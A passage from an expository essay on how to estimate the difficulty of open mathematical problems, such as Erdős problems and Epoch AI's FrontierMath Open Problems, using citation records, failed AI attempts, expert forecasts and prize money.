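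People who submit AI proofs often cannot do this filtering themselves. Quanta Magazine reports that Price does not think he understands enough mathematics to verify his solutions, and that he relies on Barreto to help him find people who can. Bloom told the magazine that he increasingly sees papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked and no human has read. After GPT-5.5 came out and the solution to Problem 1196 attracted publicity, Tao counted nearly twenty claimed full or partial solutions awaiting assessment on his GitHub page, compared with at most one or two at a time before.

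The way AI systems write proofs can slow down checking. Referees for First Proof's second batch repeatedly found that solutions explained routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. Writing proofs in Lean spares experts much of this reading, but they must still work out whether an accepted proof contains an idea worth knowing.

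The scoring of First Proof's third batch took into account the effort of reading solutions. A wrong solution could receive a negative mark, while a blank page or an openly partial result scored zero for correctness. Under this rule, a system that recognises when it has failed does better than one that solves the same problems but submits wrong solutions to the rest, presented as correct. Most announcements of solved problems give no information about that ability, although it largely determines whether a cheap solver saves experts any time.

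## Estimating difficulty from the written record

Problem lists almost never state how many hours people have spent on each problem. But a careful reader can roughly estimate the effort from papers, partial results and online comments. The estimate may easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but it can still distinguish a problem that has had thousands of hours of work from one that has had twenty.

### Two entries on Bloom's list

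Problem 7 concerns covering systems, which are finite sets of arithmetic progressions that together contain every whole number. For example, every whole number leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2, 0 by 3, 1 by 4, 5 by 6 or 7 by 12. These divisors, called moduli, are all different, but most are even. Erdős and John Selfridge asked whether the moduli of a covering system can all be different, odd and greater than 1.

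Estimating the effort spent on such a problem starts with finding every place where someone stated it, because later authors cite whichever version they happened to read, and the wording may vary. The next step is to find the later papers that cite each of these sources. Many will mention the problem only in an introduction or a list of open questions. The ones to keep are those that prove something about the problem or a special case of it.

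The record for Problem 7 is a series of dated partial results. Simpson and Zeilberger showed in 1991 that if the odd moduli are also squarefree, at least 18 different primes must divide them. Guo and Sun raised this to 22 in 2005. In 2019 Hough and Nielsen proved that in any covering system with different moduli greater than 1, at least one modulus is divisible by 2 or 3. In 2021 Balister, Bollobás and three co-authors ruled out odd squarefree moduli altogether, but the general question remained open.

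Forum comments come last. They can reveal attempts that never became papers. One such comment led to van Doorn and Tao's paper on Problem 1102.

Problem 872, the two-player game in which Erdős never specified who moves first, has a much thinner record. The players take turns choosing numbers from 2 to *n*, and no chosen number may divide another. One player wants a long game and the other a short one. Erdős asked, among other things, whether the player who wants a long game can always make the number of moves at least some fixed fraction of *n*. The question seems to come from a single paper, published in 1992, and Bloom's site still listed it as open in late 2025.

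Simple bounds on the game's length take only a few lines to prove. If two numbers have the same largest odd divisor, one of them divides the other. The players can therefore choose at most one number for each odd number up to *n*, so the game ends within about *n*/2 moves. When the game ends, no number can be added, so every prime up to *n* must divide some chosen number. Two primes above √*n* cannot divide the same number up to *n*, so the game lasts at least as many moves as there are primes between √*n* and *n*, roughly *n*/log *n*. The closest published work concerns a similar game on graphs, in which two players add edges without forming a triangle.

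Converting these records into hours takes guesswork. If each of the four papers on Problem 7 took 500 hours and unpublished attempts added another 1,000, the problem had received 3,000 hours of work by 2021. Problem 872 may have received 20. In the gamma model used earlier, the chance of a solution in the next 50 hours would be 0.8% for Problem 7 and 24% for Problem 872.

Tao writes on his GitHub page that if an Erdős problem appears only once in the literature, with little record of any follow-up, this suggests that it belongs to the long tail. By this rule, Problem 872 is probably in the long tail and Problem 7 is not.

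The rule is quick to apply and sensible as a first guess, but it can overestimate or underestimate a problem's difficulty. Erdős posed Problem 707 in at least 16 papers, although its answer had been in print since 1947. And a problem may have no follow-up because specialists quickly judged it too hard. The rule has also become less reliable, because there may by now be many failed, unpublished AI attempts at a problem that appears in only one paper.

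### What citations count

How often a problem is cited depends heavily on the size of its field. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* counts 3,382 new papers in combinatorics between 1 March and 20 August 2026, but only 52 in K-theory and homology. Combinatorics had 65 times as many new papers that could cite a problem, so ten citations mean much less there. A fair comparison would rank a problem against others of similar age in the same field.

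Citations may also refer to something other than the problem. In his test on integer sequences, Adamczewski measured attention by counting the links and references on each sequence's page and searching a database of research papers for the sequence's catalogue number. He restricted part of the search to four areas of mathematics because other disciplines use similar codes for unrelated things.

One of the sequences lists the smaller prime in each pair of twin primes, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians have studied twin primes for generations, but the conjecture in the test, from 2016, is little more than an exercise. It states when *p*! leaves remainder 1 on division by *q*, where *p* and *q* are consecutive primes. By Wilson's theorem, (*q* − 1)! leaves the same remainder as −1. If *q* = *p* + 2, then (*q* − 1)! = (*p* + 1) · *p*!, and *p* + 1 also leaves the same remainder as −1, so *p*!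 must leave remainder 1. The proof for larger gaps is almost as short. A language model proved the conjecture for about $5, but citations of the sequence would not have shown that the conjecture was so easy.

Some papers receive most of their citations decades after publication, and researchers who study citations call them "sleeping beauties". In 2015 Ke, Ferrara and two colleagues measured this delay in 22 million papers. To score a paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in its first year to those in its most-cited year. They then added up how far the paper fell below the line in each year between, dividing each shortfall by that year's citations if there were more than one. A paper whose yearly citations rise steadily from 0 to 20 over twenty years scores 0. A paper with no citations until it receives 20 in the last of those years scores 190.

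The researchers found a continuous range of scores, with no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Many of the late citations came from other disciplines. A low citation count for an open problem is therefore reasonable evidence that few people have noticed it, but weak evidence that it is unimportant. The people with the right tools may work in another field and not have seen it.

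Someone may already have solved a problem under another name, as with Problem 1089 and "*s*-distance sets". Language models can search more widely than a person, but they also miss things. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers and used two language models in turn to remove those that were not open. They then drew 200 at random from the rest and found that at least nine had been settled in a later paper or a revised version of the original.

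### Failed attempts and partial results

Mathematicians seldom publish attempts that led nowhere, so the written record understates the effort spent on a problem, probably most of all for problems that attract strong specialists. We know about Tim Gowers's two attempts at the problem that GPT 5.6 Pro solved because he described them afterwards. A reader estimating the problem's difficulty from papers alone might have missed the time he spent on it.

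Partial results are better evidence of effort, but they can suggest either that a problem is hard or that it is easy. In Problem 7, the move from 18 primes to 22 took 14 years, and a reader in 2005 could reasonably have concluded that progress had almost stopped. By 2021, newer methods had eliminated the whole squarefree case, and a reader might have thought a full solution was close, although the remaining cases could have needed another new idea.

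It helps to check whether each result introduced a new method or extended an old one. A run of small improvements by one method suggests that the method is close to its limit. A new method that settles a large special case is more encouraging, especially if the paper explains what prevents the method from working in general. The dates matter too, since ten improvements in two years may only mean that the problem became fashionable.

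*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) proposes combining this kind of evidence into a single score for how non-trivial a conjecture is. The score counts, among other things, equivalent formulations, strong consequences, related results in the literature, results that assume the conjecture is true, and links to established hard problems. The reference set is 18 well-known unsolved problems about prime numbers.

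The score is poorly suited to finding neglected problems because nearly everything it counts accumulates as people work on a conjecture. A very hard problem that nobody has studied would therefore score about as low as an easy one. Testing the score on the reference set cannot reveal this weakness, because the set contains only famous problems. A score trained on that set would measure fame. Training one to measure difficulty would require obscure problems whose difficulty is known.

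*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) describes features of a theorem's statement, its proof and its place in a library of formal proofs. None of these features shows how long the problem was open or how many attempts failed. The paper suggests that lists such as Bloom's could supply the date a problem was posed. The date would be easy to add, but it is a poor measure of effort, and the lists do not include the number of failed attempts.

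### Questions with many readers and no answers

Unlike journals, Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, records how many people looked at an unanswered question and how they voted on it. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this information to build a test for language models, starting with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites, on subjects from mathematics to science fiction.

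A question had to be at least two years old and have no answers. It also needed a minimum number of views (200 to 2,000, depending on the site) and a minimum margin of upvotes over downvotes (5 to 75, also depending on the site). Finally, it had to be in the top 10% of its site's unanswered questions by votes. These rules left 33,916 questions.

GPT-4o then tried to answer each question, and another language model, o4-mini, estimated the chance that the answer was correct and the chance that an expert could solve the question. Nie and colleagues kept a question only if the first estimate averaged at most 40%, the second averaged at most 70%, and the question was clear, answerable in principle and objective. That left 7,685 questions, from which people selected 500.

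For the 33,916 questions that passed the rules on age, views and votes, o4-mini estimated an average chance of 77.8% that an expert could solve them. The average fell to 32.2% after the second filter, which removed questions with high estimates. If the first figure is even roughly right, the age and popularity rules had mostly selected questions that an expert could answer. But the estimates may have been too high, and nobody tested them by giving the questions to experts.

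Eight models then tried the 500 questions, and an automated checker passed at least one answer to 144 of them. By 22 September 2025, people had reviewed answers to 91 of these questions and accepted answers to 10, six of them in mathematics. Models from 2025 could therefore answer at least 2% of the 500 questions. The share may have been higher, because the reviewers found it easier to confirm that an answer was wrong than that it was right.

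Nie and colleagues picked out 25 questions with especially strong engagement. On the mathematics site, for example, a question needed at least 2,000 views and 75 net votes. The best model, o3-pro, passed the checker on 3 of these 25 questions, compared with 75 of the full 500. Reviewers examined three passing answers from this group and rejected all of them. These numbers are much too small to show whether questions with more readers are harder.

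The researchers acknowledge that some questions may have stayed unsolved through "lack of attention". This is possible even for a popular question, because few of the people who view it try to solve it. If 2,000 people view a question, 1% of them are specialists, and each specialist spends ten minutes on it, the question receives just over three hours of expert work. Votes have a similar limitation, since people can vote for a question because they want to know the answer.

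### Keeping a record of AI failures

AI attempts could provide a history for problems that people never tried. A useful record would include the system, date, budget, tools and prompt, the literature the system could consult, and how the attempt failed. The review labels in *Problem Hunting with LLMs* are a start, because they distinguish an answer that contains a mistake from one that makes partial progress or solves the problem as worded but not as intended.

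Jenne and colleagues show what we might learn from such a record. They gave their 200 conjectures to three OpenAI models in turn, passing each unresolved conjecture to the next model along with the failed attempts.

| Model | Conjectures tried | Claimed proof or counterexample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 82 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 26 | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 17 | 18% |

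The share fell even though the researchers chose a stronger model each time, as one would expect from depletion. The comparison is rough because only the first model could search the web, and new copies of the same models checked the claims for correctness. They upheld 84% of the claims, but no outside experts reviewed them.

Many of the conjectures had probably received little effort before the test. According to a reviewing model, about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two models that passed the checks were standard examples that a specialist would try early. Some counterexamples only exploited a condition missing from the conjecture's statement. Jenne and colleagues conclude that papers contain some open conjectures that nobody has attempted and some on which the papers' authors expect progress.

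The failed attempts typically contained five to eight proved statements each, but neither the number of these statements nor the length of an attempt predicted whether the next model would succeed. Seven of the third model's 11 proofs built on earlier failed attempts, so a recorded failure can make a problem easier for the next solver as well as suggest that it is hard.

Whether an AI system solves a problem also depends on how people run it. Yao and colleagues gave seven AI agents 40 recently solved problems, with three hours for each. Without access to published solutions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved none and GPT-6.1-sol solved two. Both tended to stop within minutes. When the researchers kept resuming the same sessions until the time ran out, the two agents solved four and seven. A record of only the first run would have listed three-hour failures for problems the agents had worked on for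 a few minutes.

Erdős problem 152 was among the 40. The agents failed on it in all 28 attempts without live web access, although DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had already solved it. With live web access, they succeeded in 11 of 14 attempts, each time after opening a page that links to the published proof. The 28 failures show only that those agents could not find a proof under those conditions.

Repeated failures by one model can also add less information than their number suggests. Suppose a model either has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each run or has a blind spot and can never solve it, and that the two possibilities start out equally likely. After ten failures, the chance of a blind spot is 90%. Further failures would raise that chance but would not show whether a specialist, or a differently trained model, would share the blind spot.

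AI failures measure how hard a problem is for AI systems with particular tools and budgets, rather than for a specialist. The two may be related, but an AI system can easily check thousands of possible counterexamples and may still fail to complete a short proof because Lean's library lacks something it needs. A record of failures is most useful for predicting how similar systems will perform.

### Do these signals predict which problems people solve?

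No published study appears to have tested whether a problem's written record predicts if it will be solved. Adamczewski comes closest, comparing success rates on his 492 conjectures by number of citations, proposer and year of the conjecture. But Gemini left out famous problems when it chose the conjectures, and the citations were to the sequences rather than the conjectures. The comparison therefore cannot show how well a long history of attempts predicts difficulty.

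Jenne and colleagues tested predictions from a language model, which had scored each conjecture before the attempts on how likely it was to be solved soon. The scores averaged 0.34 for conjectures with a claimed proof and 0.26 for those left unresolved. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups overlapped so much that the score would be a poor guide to any single conjecture. The conjectures also came from recent papers, so there had been little time for a record of attempts to build up.

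Yao and colleagues found that most successes without live web access were on less important problems. Three problems with an importance score of 3 accounted for 44 of the 53 solutions, while the 21 problems with a score of 5 produced only one. The selection rules explain part of this gap, so it is weaker evidence that importance predicts difficulty than it appears. The researchers normally required a score of at least 4 and admitted problems with a score of 3 only if people had recently solved them, and all three of those had short human solutions.

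A proper test would start from a dated copy of Bloom's list. Researchers would record the signals for every open problem, using only documents available on that date, and then track what happened to each one. They would count solutions found in old papers separately, since these show that the list missed a solution rather than that the problem was easy. They would also run the same AI system on every problem, because people who choose their own problems may deliberately pick those with a thin record.

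Existing catalogues of conjectures cannot replace this test. Hisano and Sornette warn that their catalogue probably leaves out many conjectures that mathematicians proved within a few years to a few decades. This omission would make conjectures look harder than they usually are.

The test would also need enough solved problems to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose a system solves 14 of 350 problems that appear in only one paper and 7 of 350 with a longer record. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 12% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence for Tao's rule. If the system solved 105 and 53 instead, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The sweeps of late 2025 and early 2026 solved too few Erdős problems for such a comparison, though newer systems may solve enough.

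Even a clear result would apply only to AI systems. Adamczewski and Bloom note that problems 90, 146 and 183 had been the subject of many papers before AI solved them, so AI can sometimes solve problems with a long human record. To measure difficulty for people, the researchers could randomly choose 30 problems with a thin record and 30 with a long one, and pay specialists to spend 20 hours on each. The experiment would take 1,200 hours, less than one person's working year. If the specialists solved 12 of the problems with a thin record and 3 of the others, that would be good evidence for the rule.

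## Estimating difficulty from expert judgment and prizes

Often little has been written about a problem, but someone who works in the field may still have a good idea of how hard it is. Erdős recorded his judgment by offering cash for solutions. More recently, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, asked mathematicians to assess unsolved problems from their own research, so that others could later compare their estimates with what happened.

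### What Erdős's prizes measured

Erdős offered rewards for hundreds of problems, according to Quanta Magazine (2017). He offered more for problems he thought important or difficult, so a $1,000 prize could reflect either judgment or both.

*Erdős on Graphs*, by Chung and Graham, lists two prizes that Erdős offered for related questions about Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number *R*(*k*) is the smallest number of people that guarantees there are *k* who all know one another or *k* who are all strangers. Erdős offered $100 for a proof that the *k*-th root of *R*(*k*) approaches a limit as *k* grows, and $250 for the limit itself. Finding the limit includes proving that it exists, so the larger prize was for the harder task. But it was also for the more informative answer, so even here we can't tell how much of the difference in prize money reflects difficulty and how much reflects significance.

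Erdős offered $1,000 for the sunflower problem. A sunflower is a family of sets in which every two sets have the same overlap, and the problem is to determine how many sets of a given size guarantee that some of them form a sunflower. According to Erdős Problems, he wrote that he did not see why this was so difficult. He presumably knew it was hard because people had failed to solve it, so the prize may reflect those failures more than any insight into the problem.

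If the prizes tracked difficulty, problems with larger prizes should have stayed open longer. No published study appears to have checked this, and some individual cases fit the pattern while others don't. Erdős offered $10,000, perhaps rashly, for a proof about unusually large gaps between primes, and mathematicians found one in 2014. A $500 problem, to find the smallest number of different distances *n* points in the plane can have, was still open in March 2025, according to Erdős Problems. Guth and Katz had come within a factor of about √(log *n*) of the conjectured answer. A $5,000 problem about arithmetic progressions was also open. These two come from a page of 17 problems, six of them solved by then, which is too few to compare prize levels. Quanta Magazine counted only three payouts since 1998 on about 200 graph problems.

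A larger sample would still be hard to interpret. Money attracts solvers, so a large prize could lead to a hard problem being solved sooner. Erdős also offered different amounts for the same problem at different times, and Bloom's site shows the highest. If he raised some offers because the problems remained unsolved, problems solved early would have missed those increases. Problems that stayed open longer would then have larger listed prizes, even if his first offers did not predict how long a problem would stay open.

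A fair test would use the amount Erdős first offered, adjusted for inflation, and follow each problem from the date of that offer. It should be possible to find the dates, because Combinatorics Foundation's *Erdős Problems*, a page about honouring the prizes, requires that an offer appear in one of Erdős's own publications. The test would also need to exclude problems like 707, whose $1,000 prize was for a conjecture that Hall had already disproved in print.

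### Problems that specialists had failed to solve

Epoch AI released the pilot version of *FrontierMath: Open Problems* early in 2026 with 14 problems, and expanded the collection to 50 on 31 July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, usually from their own research. An editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, decides which are notable enough to include. Mathematicians must have seriously tried and failed to solve each problem.

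A computer program must also be able to check a proposed solution, so most of the problems require finding a concrete object or an algorithm. One is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have the symmetry group M23. A computer can quickly test whether a given polynomial works, but searching for one at random is hopeless.

The board assigns each problem to one of four tiers, which Epoch AI defines as follows.

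| Tier | What Epoch AI means by it |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Posed at least 10 years ago, tried by at least two independent teams, and connected to broader questions |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were of this quality |
| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would make time to understand the outline of the solution |
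| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it could be among the year's best results |

Only the lowest tier's definition includes how long a problem has been open or who has tried it. The other three definitions describe how mathematicians would receive a solution, so the tiers rate a problem's significance.

Epoch AI's announcement of the pilot version of *FrontierMath* includes estimates of effort and difficulty from the person who proposed each problem. The estimated number of mathematicians who had made a serious attempt ranges from 2–4 for some problems to 50–100 for others. The proposers also guessed how long the mathematician most capable of solving the problem would have to work on it full time for a 50% chance of success. Their answers range from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

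The proposers stressed that these time estimates might be "no better than noise". Epoch AI thinks they still carry some information because they span such a wide range. This seems reasonable, since someone who cannot tell two months from six may still be able to tell two months from five years.

### Brian's problem

Will Brian, a mathematician at UNC Charlotte, proposed the first problem on the list that an AI system solved. It concerns a collection of points and some groups of those points, with every point in at least one group. Any selection of groups has a count, which is the number of points that lie in exactly one of the selected groups. The problem is to include as many points as possible while keeping the count for every selection at *n* or below.

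For *n* = 2, three points *a*, *b* and *c* are possible, with groups {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}. Choosing either group gives a count of two, and so does choosing both, because *a* then lies in two chosen groups and doesn't count. For larger *n*, a known construction builds a solution from two of about half the size, and when *n* is a power of two it gives *n* + (*n*/2) log<sub>2</sub> *n* points. Brian asked for a construction that beats this by a constant factor. He and Paul Larson had conjectured in 2019 that one exists, but failed to find it then and in several later attempts, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*.

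Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* records one mathematician's forecast for the problem. He thought that about 10 mathematicians knew it well, that 5–10 had seriously tried it, and that an expert would need one to three months to solve it. He put the chance that it was solvable as stated at 95–99%. He expected a solution to appear in a standard specialty journal and thought it fairly likely to lead to more interesting mathematics.

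We can check two of his estimates against each other with the exponential model from earlier. Suppose each attempt was two weeks of full-time work by someone as capable as the expert he had in mind. With five attempts and a 50% chance of success for every three months of work, the problem would survive with probability 2<sup>−2.5/3</sup>, or 56%. With ten attempts and a 50% chance for every month of work, it would survive with probability 2<sup>−5</sup>, or 3%. The problem's survival therefore favours the three-month end of his range, unless most of the attempts were brief or repeated the same idea.

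Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Brian confirmed it and called it exciting. He had wondered whether the AI's approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. For him, at least, carrying out the idea was apparently more of an obstacle than thinking of it. He planned to publish the solution, as he had forecast.

Epoch AI then gave the problem to other models, four times each. Three recent models solved it in five of their 12 total runs, while three older models failed in all 12 of theirs. His estimate of one to three months remains untested because no human expert solved the problem.

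On 31 July Epoch AI removed the problem from the collection because it was not notable enough, and said this was true regardless of what the AI solution contained. Since Epoch AI already knew the solution, hindsight bias could have influenced the decision. But the problem dates from 2019, so it also fails the requirement that a problem be at least 10 years old. In March Epoch AI had removed another problem that AI had solved, after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable on its own.

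### Did AI solve fewer problems in the higher tiers?

Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, counts ten solved problems out of 49 in autumn 2026. AI systems solved five alone, and people working with AI solved the other five. The last column below gives a 95% interval for the success rate underlying each count.

| Tier | Solved | Problems | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 | 27% | 11–50% |
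| Solid result | 2 | 18 | 11% | 1–35% |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 | 17% | 0.4–64% |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 | 33% | 1–91% |

The total of 49 matches Epoch AI's change log, which records 50 problems at the end of July and one later removal. The log gives no counts by tier, and one of He's counts may be wrong. Epoch AI rated the M23 polynomial a major advance in its pilot, and mathematicians working with AI found it in August. He also describes a solved problem about committee elections as a major advance. If both belong in that tier, He's count should be two solved out of six. Epoch AI may have moved the M23 problem to another tier, or He may have left it out because Epoch AI at first credited the solution to humans.

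Five of the ten solutions count as AI results only because Epoch AI changed its rules. Until 16 September, Epoch AI credited AI only with results obtained without human direction. It then added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which Epoch AI published at the end of July, reported three problems solved by AI.

The observed shares do not decline from the lowest tier to the highest. The two lower tiers together have eight solutions to 40 problems, or 20%, and the two upper tiers have two solutions to nine, or 22%. But nine problems are too few to rule out a decline. If the true rate in the upper tiers were 10%, half that of the lower ones, there would still be about a 23% chance of two or more solutions there.

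Because the counts are so small, the solution rates also depend on which problems Epoch AI removed. With Brian's problem included, the lowest tier would have seven solutions to 23 problems, or 30%. Epoch AI also withdrew a problem about knots, unsolved at the time, because its checking program was flawed. With that problem included, the highest tier would have one solution to four problems, or 25%.

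Even with many more problems, the tiers might show no gradient, because they do not rate difficulty. David Roe's problem in the "Solid result" tier asks for an explicit description of the symmetries of all finite extensions of the 2-adic numbers, a number system used to study divisibility by powers of 2. Mathematicians already had such a description for every odd prime. Roe suggested that the main difficulty was that the answer would probably be messy. A gap like this can be worth filling even if the work is more tedious than deep. According to Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of \(\mathbb{Q}_2\)*, Roe obtained an answer from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 that passed the checking program, and a written solution followed.

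The count also depends on what Epoch AI treats as one problem. The solved "Breakthrough" problem is to prove, by a method that Roger Apéry used in 1979, that five constants are irrational. One of them is ζ(5), the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>5</sup> + 1/3<sup>5</sup> + …. People working with AI used a different method to prove that ζ(5) is irrational, and Epoch AI's *Apéry-Style Irrationality Proofs via Linear Recurrences* marks the whole problem as solved. If Epoch AI had listed the five constants separately, the tier's success rate would have been different.

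Some of the problems probably have no solution of the required kind, either because the object does not exist or because it is too large for the program to check. From rough guesses about each problem, Epoch AI estimates that this is true of at least 10% and probably less than 40%. Leaving those problems out would raise the overall success rate from 20% to between 23% and 34%. It could also change the order of the tiers. For example, if half of the 18 "Solid result" problems had no such solution, that tier's rate would be two out of nine, or 22%, instead of 11%.

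Finally, solvers put more effort into some problems than others. Epoch AI gives each major new model four attempts per problem, but outside teams choose which problems they work on and can put far more effort into them. If they prefer the most famous problems, the upper tiers will have more solutions than their difficulty would suggest.

### Where expert judgment goes wrong

The three editorial board members disagree about what their collection measures. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Romik calls the problems' open status a "strong, honest signal" of their difficulty. Bloom says it offers no guarantee, and Litt thinks some solutions may already be implicit in published work. Romik's view is more plausible here than it would be for an ordinary list, because people have seriously tried these problems. But attempts by two teams are enough to meet the minimum, and both teams may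 have tried the same approach.

Taste affects significance ratings more than estimates of difficulty. Bloom expects every mathematician to think that some problems on the list do not belong there, and Litt says he does not care for some of them but defers to specialists. Taste can still affect difficulty estimates indirectly, since people who find a problem dull will not have thought about it for long.

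Specialisation is a more serious limit on expert judgment. If only about 10 people know a problem well, as Brian estimated for his, an organiser who wants five independent opinions must ask half of them. Some will have worked together, and most will know the same methods. They can judge how close those methods come to a solution, but may overlook a short proof from another field, as number theorists apparently did with Problem 707.

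Experts also tend to have a view on which answer is true. Suppose specialists are 95% sure of a conjecture and think proving it would take two years. If it is false, they could spend those two years failing to prove it, while a search for a counterexample might succeed in a week. Their estimate combines a belief about whether the conjecture is true with a belief about how much work a proof would take, and either can be wrong independently of the other.

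Epoch AI leaves out problems that ask for a counterexample when mathematicians agree that none exists. This is sensible, because failing to find an object that doesn't exist would reveal nothing. But the rule excludes cases in which the consensus is wrong, and an AI system that searches without strong expectations may have the most to offer in those cases.

Even the person who posed a problem can misjudge what a solution requires. Erdős thought his conjecture about progressions in dense sets of numbers was the only way to approach the question of whether the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions. Ben Green and Terence Tao proved that they do without proving his conjecture, which Erdős Problems still listed as open in 2025. Anyone who had judged the question about primes to be as hard as the conjecture would have overestimated its difficulty.

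Human time may also be a poor guide to AI time. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and one of Epoch AI's problems was to find one with 668 rows. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Levent Alpöge announced one that he had found with two other people and Claude, and that he called the work "weekend fun". The time they took with an AI system is weak evidence of how many years a specialist would have needed without it.

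### How to get better estimates

Several independent raters would be better than one. Suppose a single rater's estimate of the time needed is typically wrong by a factor of ten, too high as often as too low. Averaging the logarithms of four independent estimates would reduce the typical error to a factor of about three. But if half of the variance in their errors comes from something they share, such as the same mistaken belief about which answer is true, four raters would still be wrong by a factor of about six, and a hundred by a factor of about five. People from neighbouring fields and anyone who doubts the consensus are therefore worth including, even if they know the problem less well. The raters should also answer before they discuss the problem.

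Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems as difficult and significant, a selection Epoch AI calls highly subjective. There is no second set of ratings to compare with his.

Probabilities are more useful than labels such as "hard". A rater could give the chance that the statement is true and then, for each possible answer, the chance that a specialist would settle it within a month, a year or ten years. The board's own predictions lack such numbers. Litt expects a burst of easier solutions followed by a lull, and Bloom expects batches of solutions separated by long quiet periods, so almost any sequence of results could fit either prediction.

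A stated probability can be graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. Brian's estimate of about 97% that his problem was solvable scores about 0.0009, while a guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. In April 2026, traders in *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on the hardest math problems*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, gave a 51% chance that AI would solve a "Breakthrough" problem by the end of 2027. That forecast will score about 0.25 whatever happens. The proof about ζ(5) also shows why the question must be precise, since the outcome could depend on whether a solution by people and AI together counts.

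The outcome of one forecast is weak evidence of an expert's accuracy, so experts need to be scored on many problems. If an expert gives each of 40 problems a 20% chance of being solved within a year, and those estimates are accurate, about eight should be solved, typically give or take two or three by chance. Even if only four were solved, that would be weak evidence that the expert was too optimistic. AI systems now solve some of the problems first, so fewer and fewer outcomes can be used to score estimates of how long a person would need.

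First Proof tests AI systems on problems that have been solved but not published, and the same problems could test specialists' estimates of difficulty. The project's organisers could show the bare statements to other specialists, ask how long each would take to solve, and compare the answers with the time the original solvers spent. This would measure the specialists' accuracy within a few weeks instead of decades. The test would exclude problems that nobody can solve, so a rater who did well might still fail to recognise a very hard problem.

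## Well-studied problems that AI systems solved

OpenAI's models have solved three much-studied Erdős problems, numbers 90, 146 and 183, which Adamczewski and Bloom single out. AI systems' successes are therefore not limited to neglected problems. Bloom has criticised the use of his list of Erdős problems as a measure of AI progress, but he considers these three famous in their fields and calls their solution a "watershed moment".

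### The unit distance conjecture

Problem 90 is the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The aim is to place *n* points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly distance 1 apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid gives *n*<sup>1+*C*/log log *n*</sup> pairs for some constant *C*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> once *n* is large.

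He could prove only an upper bound of order *n*<sup>3/2</sup>, which follows from the fact that two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3 in 1984. Others have since found simpler proofs of their bound, but nobody has lowered the exponent further.

There is good evidence that mathematicians had tried to solve the unit distance problem. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), where nine mathematicians explain and comment on the AI proof, Noga Alon says he believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Erdős offered $300 for it in 1982 and $500 by 1995, and Bloom's site lists 14 places where Erdős discussed it. Some of the work was not public until this year. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance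 problem* (Senger, 2026) describes an attempt to improve on the exponent 4/3, which Senger worked on mostly between 2015 and 2021 before getting stuck. He made it public only because the AI result had revived interest.

Bloom had also rated the problem before anyone knew the answer, so hindsight cannot have influenced his rating. On 16 April 2026 he included it in his blog post "Top 10 Erdős Problems", which he wrote because some people had concluded from earlier AI solutions that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within about a month.

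### How the counterexample works

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. It had tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems but did not say how many.

Erdős's construction treats each grid point (*a*, *b*) as the complex number *a* + *bi*. Two grid points are √65 apart if the squares of the horizontal and vertical distances between them add up to 65. Since 65 = 1<sup>2</sup> + 8<sup>2</sup> = 4<sup>2</sup> + 7<sup>2</sup>, a point can have 16 neighbours at this distance, counting every order and sign. Most points in a large grid have all 16, and shrinking the grid turns the distance into 1. Multiplying 65 = 5 × 13 by another prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of neighbours, so 65 × 17 gives 32. But each new prime is larger than the last,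 and the grid has to grow with the product, so the number of neighbours per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*.

Erdős kept one number system and used more and more primes, but the AI proof fixes a set of primes and uses a sequence of larger and larger number fields, which are number systems made by adding the roots of a polynomial to the fractions. Each number in these fields has *f* complex coordinates, where *f* grows along the sequence. In Erdős's grid, *f* is 1.

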